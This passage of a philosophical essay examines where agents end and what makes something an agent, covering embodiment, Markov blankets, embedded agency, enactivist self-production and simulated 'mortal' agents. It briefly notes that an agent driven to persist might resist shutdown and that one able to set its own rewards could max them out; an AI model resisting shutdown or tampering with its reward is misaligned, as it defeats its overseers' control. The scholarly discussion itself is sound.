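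The passive walker is awkward for that view in another way, because it has a body but isn't an agent. Its interaction with the ground keeps its gait steady, but it has no sensors, controller or goal, so it doesn't meet the definition of an agent as something that senses and acts toward a goal or norm. A good body can make an agent's work easier, but having one isn't enough to make something an agent.

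### Being coupled to something and being made of it

The remaining objection is that being coupled to cognition does not make something part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Embodied Cognition* describes the field as united by the idea that the body, or its interactions with the environment, "constitute or contribute to" cognition. These are very different claims. Oxygen contributes to thinking, but nobody supposes that it is part of thought. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that advocates of embodied and extended minds regularly slide from contribution to constitution, and they call this the coupling-constitution fallacy.

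Adams and Aizawa give the example of the metal strip in an old thermostat, which bends as the air warms and in turn affects the air. The strip and the room are tightly coupled, but only the strip bends. They also imagine someone asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and being told that it was coupled to a mathematician. They hold that a process is cognitive because of the kind of process it is, and in particular because it involves representations whose meaning doesn't derive from anyone's conventions. In their view, such processes occur in brains but, so far as we know, not in pencils or sponges.

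Clark replied that the pencil joke doesn't rule out the pencil being part of a mind, because a part of a mind needn't have a mind itself. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think, even when connected to the rest of the monkey, but it is part of a system that does. This reply defeats the joke, but it doesn't give Adams and Aizawa the reason they ask for to count the pencil as a part when we don't count the oxygen.

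Froese and colleagues (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, try to supply one from dynamical systems theory. They evolved two simulated agents that interact by sound. Like the controller of the robot and the lamp, each agent's network has only one changing quantity. A continuous system with one such quantity can't oscillate by itself, and one with fewer than three can't behave chaotically. But when the agents interacted, the network's activity oscillated and had mathematical signatures of chaos. Froese and colleagues conclude that the activity is a property of the whole system of both brains, both bodies and the environment between them. They see the supposed fallacy as a misunderstanding of what nonlinear interaction does.

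Froese and colleagues' result is correct, and it shows that we can't study the network alone and add the world afterwards. It is less convincing as an answer to Adams and Aizawa. A cork bobs only when the water moves, but we don't conclude that the sea is part of the cork. Froese and colleagues could answer that the cork has little effect on the sea, whereas each of their agents alters the signal it receives from the other. That difference is real, but a thermostat and a room also alter each other, and only the thermostat's strip bends. Mutual influence means that an explanation of the activity has to mention both parties, but it doesn't show that both are parts of one mind.

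Much of the embodied case survives this objection, because most of it concerned behaviour. The process by which Beer's agent catches circles includes the falling circle, just as the process that produces the robot's overshoot includes its wheels, and Adams and Aizawa can accept both statements. They can also accept Zednik's account of mechanisms with parts outside the head, since it explains how a task gets done by listing whatever contributes to it. A mechanism for catching circles includes circles, but few people would say that the agent includes them. We need a criterion other than coupling to determine which parts of the mechanism belong to the agent.

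## Where does the agent end, and who decides?

Before training a robot, researchers have to decide which parts of it are the agent. Their decision determines what the agent can do, what it can sense and what it is trying to achieve, and usually more than one choice works.

### One arm, three boundaries

Take a robot arm that moves small parts from a tray to a box. A neural network controls it, with a motor at each joint and a camera above the gripper. It lifts the parts with a suction wand that it holds in the gripper. We could draw the agent-environment boundary in at least three places:

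| Boundary around | Action | Observation | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | voltages sent to the joint motors | joint angles, joint speeds and camera pixels, received as numbers | a high total of rewards that arrive from outside |
| The network and the body | movements of the gripper and its force on the wand | light on the camera lens, pressure of the wand on the gripper | parts in the box, scored by a calculation inside the robot |
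| The network, the body and the wand | suction and pushes on the parts | light on the lens, resistance of the parts to the suction cup | parts in the box, scored as before |

The choice of row doesn't change how the arm moves, but it does change whether a fault belongs to the agent or to its environment. If a motor weakens, the agent in the first row is as capable as before, but its environment has become harder to control. In the second row, the agent itself has become weaker. A worn suction cup is a fault in the environment unless the boundary includes the wand.

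Moving the boundary also affects whether the goal seems to belong to the agent. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards), suggest giving such an arm +1 for each object it places and a small penalty for jerky movement. Some program inside the robot probably calculates these numbers, but the network only receives them. If the boundary encloses the whole robot, the calculation happens inside the agent, and the goal looks more like the agent's own. Franklin and Graesser required an agent to pursue "its own agenda", so moving the boundary is enough to make the arm a better candidate for agency.

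### Why textbooks and roboticists disagree about the body

Sutton and Barto place the agent's boundary close to the network. They count a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment, along with an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs, because they treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside it. The arm's network can output any voltage in its range, but it can't move the elbow instantly to any position, because the elbow has mass and the motor has limited strength. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control", not of its knowledge. Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's Cube works and still be unable to solve it. Rewards have to come from outside the agent because they define the task, and an agent that could set them at will could give itself the maximum reward without lifting any parts.

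Dong and colleagues draw the line further out. They define an embodied agent as

A = (F, H, B),

where F is a foundation model, the large network that makes the important decisions, H is its harness and B is its body. Everything that the agent senses and acts on through the body is environment. They count hand-held tools as part of the body, so the wand is inside the agent and the parts it lifts are outside. Distance is irrelevant, since the model may run in a data centre far from the arm. Their reason for including the body is that the agent can change it, for example by choosing or designing a new gripper for a task. Poole and Mackworth's textbook also includes the body. Its section *Agents and Environments* describes an agent as a body plus a controller.

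Both arguments appeal to what the agent can change, and they reach opposite conclusions largely because they consider different timescales. Within a fraction of a second, the network has full control of its commands but only partial control of the elbow. Over months of development, the gripper can be changed as much as the software. Neither rule works if we take it literally. A network can't set its own weights arbitrarily, so Sutton and Barto's rule seems to put most of the network outside the agent. And a robot that can redesign its gripper can also rearrange its workbench, which Dong and colleagues count as part of the environment. Their definition actually depends on the body's role in sensing and acting.

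Sutton and Barto might not object to the wider boundary, since they allow different boundaries for different purposes. A complicated robot may contain several agents, with one agent's decisions forming part of the situation another faces. In an exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, torques at the tyres or choices of where to go, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift as an agent gains control. A learner driver, for instance, might first choose each movement of the wheel and later treat "turn left" as a single action.

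Where researchers draw the line can still influence what they build. In *Time to Take Embodiment Seriously*, Martin (2022) criticises reinforcement learning for treating the body as a passive channel for sensor readings and motor commands. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to roll back and forth to gain momentum, and researchers count that momentum as part of the environment. Martin would credit it to the agent, and he describes the gait of a passive walker as a kind of action. The second claim seems too broad, because the walker isn't an agent. Martin accepts that a network can, in principle, learn to exploit its body by trial and error, but he is probably right that engineers who treat the sensors and motors as given will pay little attention to learners that could reorganise them.

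All three boundaries apply only when the arm is switched on. A trained policy, stored as a file of weights, is a mathematical function that neither senses nor acts. Someone has to run it repeatedly, feed it sensor readings and pass its outputs to the motors. This running loop is the candidate for agency, and people who call the policy itself an agent confuse a description of behaviour with something that behaves. A sleeping person can still count as an agent on this view, because her brain and senses keep running and a loud noise will wake her. The distinction also affects how many agents there are, since a factory that runs the same file on a hundred arms has one policy but, on most ways of drawing the boundary, a hundred agents.

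### How the best policy depends on the boundary

Jiang (2019) showed in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that where we draw this boundary affects more than vocabulary. It also affects quantities that reinforcement learning theory usually treats as facts about a problem. He begins with a program that plays video games from the screen. Engineers usually shrink the image before the network receives it, and we can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent.

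Suppose the robot arm sorts parts that arrive in random order, half of them red and half orange. It gets a reward of 1 for putting a red part in the left box or an orange part in the right box, and 0 otherwise. Its camera records colour, but a processing step turns the picture grey before the network receives it.

If the processing belongs to the agent, the agent observes a colour picture. The best policy sends red parts left and orange parts right and earns 1 per part, although this particular agent could never carry it out because it discards the colours. If the processing belongs to the environment, the agent observes a grey picture in which all parts look alike, and no policy can average more than 0.5 per part. The optimal policy and its value therefore differ between the two descriptions, even though the machine is the same. The value of a fixed policy does not change. For example, always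 using the left box earns 0.5 per part under either description, which we could check by running the arm and counting the rewards.

Jiang's smallest example shows the trouble this causes for theory. Two situations are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. A learner that treats the situations alike predicts 0.5. If the boundary hides the difference between them, this prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If the boundary leaves the difference visible, the prediction is wrong in both situations, and the same theorem guarantees only −0.5. The second guarantee is useless because rewards can't fall below zero and a learner with one action can't choose badly.

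The mismatch can also undermine learning from an expert. If the arm's earlier movements influence how many red parts arrive, a learner that sees in grey should do whatever brings more red parts and then always use the left box. An expert that sees in colour earns 1 whatever arrives, so it has no reason to influence the supply, and its demonstrations may be useless to the learner. In the most extreme case, which Jiang calls "boundary 0", the environment's state includes the outcomes of all future random events, so an optimal agent would know them in advance.

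One could reply that a policy the machine can't carry out was never a real option. Jiang's remedy is similar. He judges a learner against the best that its own set of candidate functions can achieve, and under his assumptions the result no longer depends on the boundary. This works well while the learner's machinery is fixed. But if engineers or the agent itself might replace the processing step, we have to decide which replacements count as options for the agent, which again raises the question of where the boundary lies. Moving the boundary doesn't change what the arm does, but it does change how far the arm falls short of the best it could do. This is awkward for any definition of agency that relies on a goal or norm.

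### Markov blankets

If agents had natural boundaries, we wouldn't have to choose where they end. The best-known proposal for such a boundary uses Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with probabilities.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) explain the Markov blanket with the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in the house, which sets off the alarm. A power surge can also set it off. Gloria, a neighbour, calls the owner when she hears the alarm. In a diagram of these influences, the blanket of any variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For movement, these are the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Once we know the state of all four, we learn nothing more from Gloria's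 call about whether anything moved.

Karl Friston and his colleagues use blankets to say what separates a thing from its surroundings. The idea is part of their free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes self-organising systems as minimising a single quantity. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) divides the world into internal states μ, external states η and the blanket states b between them. The blanket has sensory states, which external states influence directly, and active states, which they don't. The defining condition, as given in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, is

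p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

Once we know the state of the blanket, learning the state of the inside gives us no further information about the outside, and vice versa. A brain's blanket consists of sensory receptors and muscles, and a bacillus's consists of the cell membrane and certain protein filaments. *Multiscale integration* makes the strong claim that a blanket is the boundary that "sets something apart from that which it is not", and *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argues that every living system has one.

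This is appealing because we could, in principle, check the equation without first deciding what a system is for. But the equation doesn't settle which of the three lines around the robot arm is the agent's boundary. Camera signals and motor commands might screen off the network, the surface of the body might screen off the whole robot, and a surface that includes the wand might screen off the robot and wand together. Kirchhoff and colleagues welcome such nesting, since cells with blankets can assemble into an organism with a blanket of its own. Nesting makes sense in biology, but it means that finding a blanket can at best confirm a candidate boundary. We would still need another reason to call one of several blankets the agent's.

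The equation can also fail where we would expect it to hold. Suppose the camera sees a part on the left of the tray, and then a box blocks its view. The current picture shows only the box, but the network may still store the part's position. Its internal state then contains information about the outside that is missing from the current sensor readings and motor commands, so these don't form a blanket at that moment. A defender could use the whole history of readings instead, and some later versions of the theory consider paths through time, but then the boundary is no longer a surface one could point to.

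Bruineberg and colleagues object that the literature confuses the original tool, which they call a "Pearl blanket", with a supposed physical boundary, which they call a "Friston blanket". A Pearl blanket belongs to a model. In the alarm diagram, for instance, the alarm's blanket includes John's tinnitus, because the tinnitus and the alarm both affect whether he calls. This is statistically correct, but the tinnitus is not part of the alarm's physical boundary. They conclude that treating a blanket as a physical boundary requires further philosophical premises, however well the mathematics works. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, criticises the distinction. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that a useful tool doesn't establish a real boundary, but they see a continuum between the two readings.

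Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, object to the mathematics. They found that neither of two published versions of the blanket condition implies the other. They also found that, in a six-step argument that the states inside a blanket encode beliefs about the outside, three of the steps each fail on their own, whichever condition is used. If they are right, that argument doesn't rule out a system that has a blanket but whose internal states represent nothing. They note that their critique doesn't address a different claim, made in later work, about the most likely internal states.

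Researchers also disagree about how common Markov blankets are. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines two standard models of systems out of equilibrium, as living things are, and finds that blankets are difficult to obtain. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) replies that this difficulty is a feature of small systems and that essentially all large physical systems have blankets. If so, blankets may be objective, but having one doesn't distinguish an agent from a rock. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the difficulties to the earlier focus on static blankets, and uses moving ones to handle things with shifting boundaries, such as flames and organisms. This seems a real improvement in finding objects, but it doesn't identify which of them are agents, since a flame presumably isn't one.

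### Agents inside their environments

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) doubt that an agent in the real world has a clean boundary. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can alter his mind. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same kinds of parts.

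Most theories of rational action describe an agent that is separate from its environment. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not itself computable, so it can't occur in any environment that it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the first has no correct hypothesis about its surroundings, and theorems that assume it has one no longer apply.

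Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* describes a line around Alexei that only sensations and motor commands can cross. A person violates it by eating a psychedelic mushroom, which alters the thinking itself, or by dropping an anvil on her own head. Similarly, a hot room may slow the robot arm's processor, or a badly placed part may land on the computer that runs its network. Both events change the agent without being observations. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* treats this kind of exposure as part of what embodiment means.

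Emmy also has trouble making choices. Suppose that she can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and knows her own workings well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. To compare the options, she has to ask what would probably happen if she took the five. If A is taking the five and B is some result, the usual formula gives

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0,

which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program that does worse. It searches for a proof that taking $5 pays more than taking $10, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Given enough time, it finds one, by way of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Finding the proof makes the program take the $5. In ordinary logic, any "if" statement with a false first half is true, so "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing" is then true as well, and the proof is correct. Alexei avoids these problems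 because his button presses come from outside the world he is reasoning about.

Copies raise the boundary question even more directly. If two robots run the same code after the same experiences, they will make the same decision. Emmy could count only one robot as the agent, or treat her decision as controlling both.

Boundaries can still be useful even if Demski and Garrabrant's argument is right. A cell membrane leaks but still separates the cell from its surroundings. Factory arms rarely crush their own computers, so their engineers can safely treat the boundary as clean. The argument is a serious problem for any general theory that assumes a clean boundary, and the problem is worst for agents that can reason about and modify the machinery they run on.

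### Agency as a way of predicting behaviour

If we have some choice about where an agent ends, we may also have some choice about whether it is an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do: from its physical make-up and the laws of physics (the physical stance), from what it was built to do (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). For Dennett, roughly, a system counts as an agent if the intentional stance helps us understand it. A chess player facing a computer will do better by asking what it is trying to achieve than by tracing currents through its circuits. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, Poole and Mackworth similarly treat purpose as a modelling assumption, which may be good for a drug-sniffing dog but unnecessary for a dog that is merely part of the surroundings.

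Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal that it pursues. They then ask which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

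M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goal-based descriptions, and M_d is the same for the rule-based ones.

They tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. The device rules chose each move according to the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, different rules without any randomness. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the goal-based descriptions gave its path a probability of e^(−11.31), or about 12 in a million. The rule-based ones gave it e^(−18.16), or about 13 in a billion. The probability that it was an agent was therefore

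0.000012 / (0.000012 + 0.000000013) ≈ 0.999.

The calculation pointed just as strongly to a device when the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classed as an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach.

These verdicts are sensible, but they depend on which explanations the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. This path had a probability of e^(−64.5) under the rule-based descriptions and e^(−30.3) under goal-based descriptions that allowed the goal to change, which makes the triangle almost certainly an agent. If the goal couldn't change, the goal-based probability was only e^(−92.1), which would make the same triangle almost certainly a device. Random movement was rated 92% likely to be a device, mainly because "neither" wasn't an option.

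The advantage of describing a system as an agent also depends partly on the limits of the observer's computing power. "Heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple, so a thermostat is a borderline case. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe as trying to win than as a long list of weights, even though it only reacts to the position on the board. But an observer with unlimited computing power could write "work out the best way to reach this goal" as one more rule, which would add a fixed length to the description. Orseau and colleagues also assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs, so their test can't be used to decide where to draw the boundary.

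### Does every condition on agency need a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency is always relative to a reference frame. They start from four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. Abel and colleagues claim that each condition requires a prior choice, and these four choices make up the reference frame.

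They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or of the world. They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. Only the bird seems to act, but which things count as sources depends on the variables in our causal model. Kenton and colleagues accept this about their own causal definition of agents.

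Goals are no easier to identify. The behaviour of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees is consistent with having that temperature as a goal, and a rock's behaviour is consistent with a goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour is also consistent with a reward of zero for everything, so behaviour alone never identifies a single goal. Finally, a fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs but always the same output for the same input, so whether we call it adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we count.

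The argument is convincing about the boundary, where Jiang's results support it, but less convincing about the rest. Whether a hill counts as a mountain depends on where we set the threshold, but its height doesn't depend on us. The same seems true of much of what Abel and colleagues say about goals and adaptation. Once we define "adaptive", facts about the machine determine whether the machine is adaptive. We can also rule out some goals by intervening. If we open a window in winter, a working thermostat turns up the heating and the broken one doesn't respond, which is good evidence that only the working one is regulating the temperature.

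Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they leave open which principles for choosing frames are defensible, and mention predictive power as one possibility. If some frames predict better than others, the choice isn't arbitrary in any worrying sense. The comparison with physics sets a high standard, because physicists have exact rules for converting velocity from one frame to another and know which quantities are the same in all frames. Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical so far and leave the mathematics to later work. Jiang's finding that the value of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary is a small start on that work.

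### Must the observer already be an agent?

If a system is an agent only relative to an observer, one might ask what makes the observer an agent, since drawing a boundary looks like a purposeful action. If the observer's agency depends on a second observer, and the second's on a third, it is hard to see how anything becomes an agent.

This objection doesn't refute Abel and colleagues, because a frame of reference doesn't need anyone in it. A car moves at 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road whether or not anyone measures its speed. Similarly, the sorting arm has one best policy relative to colour pictures and another relative to grey ones, even if nobody draws either boundary. People choose which relation to talk about, but it holds whatever they choose. The observer in Orseau and colleagues' test is only a formula, which a short program could evaluate without being an agent. Researchers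 supplied its hypotheses, but this doesn't affect how well those hypotheses fit the triangle's path.

The regress is a bigger problem for the view that a system is an agent because it is useful to treat it as one. Things are useful to someone for some purpose, so this view already assumes purposes. A follower of Dennett could replace usefulness with predictive success and say that the goal-based description predicts more from less information, whoever uses it. That stops the regress, but it also makes agency depend less on observers than the word "stance" suggests. For example, a chess computer's moves fit the goal of winning even when nobody is watching.

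Some agents may also have to draw a boundary for themselves. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that a system can work out the consequences of its actions only if it represents its own boundary and its relation to the world. The robot arm, for example, can't learn how its pushes move a part if it can't distinguish them from someone else bumping the tray. The commentary concludes that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder", and here the beholder is the agent itself. This would be circular if representing a boundary created the agent, but a system can have a boundary before it represents one. A bacterium's chemistry builds and repairs its membrane, presumably without representing it, so an observer has far less freedom to decide where the bacterium ends than where the robot arm ends.

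## Must an agent keep itself in existence?

A bacterium builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and it lasts only as long as it keeps doing so. Enactivists, who base their study of mind on how living things are organised, hold that something like this is necessary for agency. They call a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its own activity makes its parts, including its boundary. If enactivists are right, most machines that engineers call agents are not agents, even if they have bodies and learn.

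### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

*Defining Agency* gives the most careful version of this view. Barandiaran and colleagues start from a minimal description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in some environment. They draw three conditions for agency from this description.

*Individuality* means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer to do so. A gas in a bottle does not meet this condition, because the bottle holds it together. Neither does a "workplace" made up of a desk, a lamp and a computer, which belong together only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

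*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of its own activity. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird takes most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings. One might instead look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings. But a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way after the first split second, and only the diver acts. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle on a weaker idea, that an agent changes the terms on which it interacts with the world:

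dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike, as Beer's equations did. The third is one-sided because, during some interval T, the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, p. The diver's muscles turn standing on rock into free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. A bird that tilts its wings also meets this requirement, so gliding can be an action. Barandiaran and colleagues admit a weakness in this account, which is that the modeller often chooses whether to treat a quantity as a condition or as an ordinary variable.

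*Normativity* means that the system regulates its activity by a norm of its own. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own muscles, but it isn't an action because it isn't directed at anything. Norms also differ from laws of nature in that a system can fail to meet them, whereas a planet can't fail to obey gravity. Barandiaran (2025) restates the idea in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, saying that in agents norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria. A ball at equilibrium is at rest at the bottom of a bowl, but a bacterium at chemical equilibrium is dead.

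Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell into which water seeps | yes | no | yes, if this benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming toward food it needs | yes | yes | yes | yes |

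The kitten fails only in this particular interaction, because its mother does the warming. It is an agent when it crawls toward her.

### The protocell and the final definition

On this account, the simplest system that meets all three conditions is a protocell, a minimal precursor of a living cell. It consists of a network of chemical reactions inside a membrane. The reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The network has individuality because it makes its own boundary. It also has a norm, because some conditions let the reactions continue and others stop them.

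A protocell could persist without acting if its surroundings supplied everything it needed. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* (Stapleton and Froese, 2015) cites some bacteria that live inside other organisms as a similar, real example. Where its surroundings supply less, a cell has to detect threatening changes and counteract them in time, for example by pumping ions out through its membrane or swimming away from a poison. Enactivists call this ability adaptivity, and it provides the asymmetry that the passive protocell lacks.

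In short, an agent on the resulting definition is a self-sustaining organisation that adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings, by norms that come from what it needs in order to persist. The full version has two parts:

1. The system is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, and would run down if it were isolated. The network as a whole also depends on conditions in its environment.
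2. The system changes the constraints on its interaction with the environment, and these changes help to maintain some of the processes that constitute it.

Strict as this definition is, it requires neither a neural network nor lifetime learning, and its model case is the swimming bacterium.

### Why an ordinary robot fails

A walking robot with a fixed controller has a body, senses its surroundings and adjusts its steps when it stumbles. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, we call it a single thing because somebody has fastened its parts together and the whole does something its designer finds useful. Walking doesn't produce or repair the robot's legs, and if the owner switches it off for a month, its parts will still be there. The engineers set the norm of staying upright, and a fall need not threaten the robot's existence.

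Learning alone doesn't give a robot norms of its own. A robot that learns to collect more of a reward written by an engineer gets better at meeting the engineer's norm. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that systems which only optimise a function fixed from outside shouldn't even serve as models of agency.

A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger is a harder case. Driving uses up charge, and charging requires driving to the dock, so if either process stops for good, the other eventually stops too. Read literally, the definition seems to make the cleaner an agent when it recharges but not when it cleans.

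Barandiaran and colleagues could exclude the cleaner with a requirement they add in a footnote, which is that the system as a whole must do the regulating, not a subsystem that follows a fixed rule such as "return when the battery is low". But this might also exclude some organisms. *E. coli* swims toward certain chemicals that it can sense but can't use as food, so part of its steering seems to follow a fixed rule too. Barandiaran and colleagues list reflexes among their unsolved problems. A better answer is that the difference between the cleaner and a cell is large, but one of degree. Recharging maintains the cleaner's activity but none of its parts, whereas a cell remakes nearly everything it consists of.

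### Habits that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and colleagues allow the "processes" in the definition to be networks of neural activity, sensorimotor loops or social habits as well as chemical reactions, so agency would be possible without metabolism. Habits are the most developed example. Someone who walks to work by the same route each day becomes more likely to take it again, and the habit fades if she stops. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* compares the place of habits in behaviour to that of the self-producing cell in biology. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* describes habits as a source of norms that don't come from metabolism, since people prefer a familiar way of doing something to others that would work equally well.

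Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, turned this idea into a simulation. They compare a habit to a path across a field. People follow the path because earlier walkers have worn down the grass, and they wear it down further as they walk. In the simulation, the field is a space in which each point stands for one combination of sensor readings and motor commands. As the robot moves, its controller leaves markers called nodes in this space, each recording how the readings and commands were changing at that point. When the robot returns to a similar state, nearby nodes push its motors to do what they did before and draw the robot toward familiar states.

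Each node has a weight w that determines how much influence it has:

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

Here d measures how close the robot's current state is to the node, from 1 for an exact match to almost 0 far away. The node gains 9 units of weight per unit of time while the robot is exactly there and loses 1 while the robot is far away, so the robot must spend about a tenth of its time there to keep the weight steady. A node that the robot hasn't revisited for 1,000 time units keeps only about 15% of its original influence, by Egbert and Barandiaran's formula.

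In the first experiment, a separate program drove a robot back and forth near a lamp for 20 time units. The habit controller then took over and continued the movement, and it resumed the same pattern after the experimenters moved the robot. In the second, a two-wheeled robot learned to approach or avoid a light during 100 time units of training, and its behaviour lasted long after the original nodes would have faded without use. The third experiment used no training. Egbert and Barandiaran scattered 5,000 nodes along random paths through the space and released the robot from random starting points. It settled into repeated movements, which they sorted by eye into five kinds. In one, the robot circled the light along a square path with rounded corners.

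The habit includes both the stored nodes and the movement, which keep each other going much as a cell's reactions and membrane do. If something prevents the robot from moving in the usual way, the nodes fade, and the movement doesn't return after that. A later analysis applies the three conditions to this model and argues that some of its structures are autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that help them persist.

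If so, the best candidate for an agent in the simulation is the habit rather than the robot, because the robot's wheels and sensors exist whatever it does. This is an odd result for anyone hoping to show that a robot can be an agent. It also means that an act can be judged by more than one norm, because, as Egbert and Barandiaran point out, a habit can harm the organism that has it. Smoking another cigarette sustains the habit but damages the smoker, so the same act is good by one norm and bad by another.

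Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether one habit is enough for agency or whether it takes a network of habits that regulate one another. The network seems the better candidate, since it is closer to what we ordinarily call a person or an animal. But their model only shows habits forming and persisting. It doesn't show a network of habits regulating itself as a whole.

### Artificial agents with something to lose

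Other researchers have tried to give artificial agents a stake in their own survival. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a simulated robot that falls over starts again. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* calls an agent mortal only if it faces terminal states, in which it can no longer act and is not reset from outside. The paper defines an agent's integrity as its ability to avoid such states, and its health as the likelihood that it will keep this ability over some period. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that changes to its sensors, policy or actuators make a terminal state more likely.

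Empowerment, the paper's proposed drive for such agents, measures how far an agent's actions can influence what happens next. An agent with eight actions that reliably lead to eight distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In a terminal state, every action has the same outcome, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An agent that seeks high empowerment over a long period will therefore tend to avoid death without any separate reward for survival.

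*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* doesn't test its framework, but it expresses the hope that vulnerable agents will come to care about others on whom their future depends. One experiment it cites gives limited support for this. Two simulated agents each had to keep an internal state within bounds to survive. An agent helped its partner only when the partner's need was part of its own drive, not when it could merely observe that need. So a shared need to survive wasn't enough to produce care in that experiment. The paper also acknowledges that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown.

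Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, simulated a mortal agent that uses language to stay alive. Its body is a single number, health, which starts at 350 and can only fall. In each encounter, a simulated partner makes a request in polite or businesslike language. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and propose an exchange, refuse but still appeal, or refuse in silence. If the partner protects the agent, the agent doesn't age during that encounter.

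Apart from some random variation, each damaging event reduces health h by

b(2 − h/350),

where b is the basic damage. The same event therefore does almost twice as much harm near death as at full health. An encounter without protection brings four ageing events with b = 1. Answering costs 1.75 and refusing with an appeal costs 0.25. At full health, silence thus costs about 4 points, a protected answer 1.75 and an unprotected answer 5.75. Counting only this immediate damage, answering is better than silence if the chance of protection is above about 44%. The agent itself compares actions by how much life it can expect to have left afterwards, and it learns from experience which ways of speaking earn protection.

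Some of the agents lived among partners who tended to reward appeals after polite requests and offers of exchange after businesslike ones. Others lived among partners with the opposite tendencies. After 60 encounters the two groups had learned opposite ways of speaking. Chen and Chen then took 200 of these trained agents, and later another 200 as a check, and continued each one under three sets of rules:

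- Damage accumulated until the agent died.
- Damage occurred, but the program restored the agent's health before the next encounter.
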